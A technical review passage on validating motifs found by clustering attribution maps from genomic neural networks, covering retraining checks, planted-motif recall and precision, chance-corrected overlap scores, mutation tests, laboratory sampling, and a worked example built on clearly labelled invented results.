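### Retraining and changing the method

Checking whether a cluster replicates requires training the network several more times and clustering the maps from each run. Two clusters count as the same if their averages match and they come from largely the same sites. The sites matter because two networks could produce similar averages from different parts of the genome.

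Three runs can be too few to judge stability. Han and Kim measured how well attributions found the listed binding sites of GATA1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first three networks scored 0.49, 0.48 and 0.49, which looked stable, but the next two scored 0.32 and 0.27 with almost the same prediction accuracy.

A cluster that appears in only one network may still describe that network correctly, and the deletion test can confirm this. But because the cluster did not replicate, the data did not force the network to learn the pattern, so the pattern is a poor candidate for a biological signal. Repeating the analysis with a second attribution method helps find patterns that come from the attribution formula. In silico mutagenesis complements a gradient-based method well, though it can miss a pattern that has a redundant partner.

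### Known answers

A user can test the accuracy of the whole pipeline on sequences with planted motifs, which programs such as the one in *inMOTIFin* (2025) can generate. The user trains a network on these sequences, clusters its attribution maps, and calculates recall (the share of planted motifs found) and precision (the share of reported patterns that match a planted motif).

*mLS-GKM* (2026) describes a test of this kind with a classifier that is not a neural network. The test used three sets of 15,000 sequences, and every sequence contained one to three copies of its set's motif. TF-MoDISco recovered all three motifs, a recall of 100%. The test was easy because all copies of a motif were identical, and recall doesn't measure how many false patterns TF-MoDISco also returned.

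Precision depends on how one counts duplicates. In Tseng and colleagues' simulation with TAL1 and GATA1, 13 of TF-MoDISco's 20 patterns matched a planted motif, which is a precision of 65%. But those 13 patterns represented only two motifs, so precision falls to 10% if duplicates don't count as correct. On five real datasets, between 11 and 41 patterns matched no relevant motif. Those counts can't be converted into precision because some of the patterns might be uncatalogued motifs.

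The user can also score individual sites. When Tseng and colleagues scanned their six simulated datasets with TF-MoDISco's motifs, 78 to 98% of the sites they found were real, and they found 53 to 86% of the planted sites. A pipeline can therefore recover a motif well and still miss almost half of its copies.

Listed binding sites provide known answers in real DNA, but the score for chance is not zero. If a motif has *L* letters and the input has *N*, a randomly placed stretch of *L* letters overlaps the motif by an average share of about

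*L* / (*N* − *L* + 1).

For 512-letter inputs, this is 0.038 for CTCF's 19-letter motif and 0.020 for MAX's 10-letter motif. Han and Kim found that it rises to about 0.07 and 0.04 if one allows for the tendency of sites to lie near the middle of the input. They correct a score *s* for a chance level π with

(*s* − π) / (1 − π).

In Han and Kim's networks, the corrected scores were 0.56 for CTCF, 0.48 for GATA1, 0.31 for MAX and slightly below zero for SP1 and TBP. They say the correction overturns the earlier grouping of these proteins, in which GATA1 was a hard case and MAX an easy one. But GATA1 already scored higher than MAX before the correction, so most of that change comes from using different networks. The correction matters more for low scores. An overlap of 0.07 would be no better than chance for CTCF but about twice the chance level for MAX.

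### Mutations that change the prediction

Results on synthetic sequences may not carry over to real ones, so Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, looked for known answers in real sequences. They took 1,195 sequences that had been classified correctly by a network that predicts where cells start translating RNA into protein, and made 717,000 copies with one changed letter each. The change reversed the prediction in 18,682 copies. They mapped each of those 18,682 with seven attribution methods and checked whether the highest score fell on the three-letter codon containing the mutation. If the mutation was in the short stretch around the start site, the highest score could fall anywhere in that stretch.

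| Mutations | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45.1% | 44.3% | 41.9% | 7.0% |
| New stop codon after the start site | 97.9% | 96.5% | 96.7% | 11.4% |
| Other changes after the start site | 3.3% | 3.6% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

Ozbulak and colleagues call layer-wise relevance propagation the most accurate method, but its lead over integrated gradients is less than one percentage point. Accuracy varied far more between kinds of mutation. Most of the methods almost always located a stop codon, which ends the protein early. For other changes after the start site, the best result was about twice the 1.5% expected from picking a letter at random. Some of these misses may not be errors, because a small change can reverse a prediction close to the threshold even though other letters contribute more. The result is an early example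 of how much a method's apparent accuracy depends on the test cases.

### Laboratory tests

Laboratory tests cost the most, and they measure a pattern's effect in the cell rather than its effect on the network. If deleting a pattern changes the network's prediction but not binding in the cell, the cluster still describes the network correctly, but the network has mispredicted the effect of the deletion.

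Zhou and colleagues recommend sampling targets at random across the whole range of attribution scores, including middling and low ones. They also recommend using positive and negative controls, registering the targets before the experiment, and reporting every result, including failures. For clusters, the sampling has to cover the list of patterns as well as the sites within each one, because a team that tests only patterns with database matches won't learn whether the unmatched ones are real. Nagai and colleagues want to add such results to the training data. That should improve the network, but those sites can then no longer be used as an independent test of it.

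### The guidelines and the objections to them

Zhou and colleagues give seven guidelines, arranged by the effort required. The last column of the table adds what each guideline would require for a cluster.

| Effort | Guideline for attribution maps | Addition for a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Use at least three methods of different kinds | Cluster each method's maps separately, then match the clusters |
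| Low | Compare with random scores and shuffled sequences | Repeat the clustering as well as the maps |
| Low | Report numbers instead of visual impressions | Decide beforehand what counts as the same cluster |
| Low | Report all test sequences, not selected examples | Report every pattern, including any discarded later |
| Moderate | Mask important positions and compare with random masking | Also edit sites that have the same letters but fell outside the cluster |
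| Moderate | Test different kinds of sequence | Check that one kind does not supply most of the members |
| High | Run laboratory tests with proper controls | Sample patterns as well as sites |

One proposed rule is to stop if the methods strongly disagree at the first stage. That rule is too strict when the methods measure different things, which in silico mutagenesis and integrated gradients do for redundant motifs. Disagreement is a reason to run the deletion and insertion tests, which take little time.

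The paper also answers five defences of less demanding practice. One is that methods such as integrated gradients have mathematical guarantees. Zhou and colleagues reply that these guarantees do not concern biology and that methods which have them still give conflicting results. Another is that a biologist can judge a map by eye. They object that people notice agreement more readily than failure, and that a highlight a few letters away from the true site looks correct. They argue that general benchmarks lack features of DNA such as its two strands and its biases in composition. They accept that laboratory tests often provide the strongest evidence, but point out that few studies can run more than a handful and that testing only the most confident cases hides the failures.

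Han and Kim's results are good evidence against the remaining defence, that an accurate network must have learned the real signals. Their networks separated the classes almost as well for SP1 and TBP as for the other three proteins, but for those two the attributions located the listed sites no better than chance.

Han and Kim also point out that the audit reported motif overlap without the random baseline that its own guidelines require. They ask authors to state the prediction for a fully masked input, the chance level of every overlap score, whether the network can do the task without letter order, and what unit each edit changes when networks use different tokens.

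### A verdict on one invented cluster

Suppose TF-MoDISco finds 24 patterns for a network that predicts a protein's binding to 500-letter sequences. One cluster has 600 seqlets, whose average reads GACCTTAC. The effects in the table are changes in the logit.

| Test | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Database match | best *q*-value 0.6 | undecided |
| Shuffled input | average predicted probability 0.08, against 0.91 for real sequences | pass |
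| Deletion | falls by 1.2, against 0.1 for random edits of equal size | pass |
| Insertion into 1,000 shuffled sequences | rises by 0.2, against 0.1 for scrambled copies | weak |
| Insertion beside a GATA site | the GATA site alone adds 1.0, both together add 2.3 | pass |
| Pipeline on shuffled sequences | 5 patterns, none similar | pass |
| 20 networks with random weights | no cluster with as strong a deletion effect, *P* = 0.048 | pass |
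| 5 retrained networks | the cluster appears in 4, mostly at the same sites | pass |
| In silico mutagenesis | the cluster appears again | pass |
| 10 planted motifs | 9 found, 3 of 12 patterns false | recall 90%, precision 75% |

The network depends on GACCTTAC, but mainly when it is beside a GATA site. Together the two add 2.3, 1.1 more than the sum of their separate effects. Publishing the pattern as a motif that works alone would be misleading. The planted motifs suggest that about 6 of the 24 patterns could be false, though they don't test this cluster directly.

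For the laboratory test, the team sorts all the sites with these letters into bands by attribution score and edits ten randomly chosen from each band.

| Attribution score | Share of all sites | Edits that reduced binding |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 8 of 10 |
| Middle | 30% | 5 of 10 |
| Low | 60% | 1 of 10 |

Edits of the same size elsewhere in the same regions reduce binding in 1 of 30 cases. Weighting each band's rate by its share of sites gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.29. So the pattern matters at roughly 29% of its sites, with a standard error of about 7 or 8 percentage points. If the team had tested only the highest-scoring sites, it would have reported 80%.

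A short checklist for a cluster covers these steps:

1. Compare predictions for real, shuffled and fully masked sequences before computing any maps.
2. Delete the pattern from member sequences and insert it into many backgrounds, with edits of equal size for comparison.
3. Repeat the attribution and clustering on shuffled sequences and on networks with random weights.
4. Retrain the network at least five times, and use a second attribution method that works differently.
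5. Measure precision and recall with planted motifs, and count duplicates separately.
6. Choose laboratory targets at random across patterns and scores, and publish the failures.
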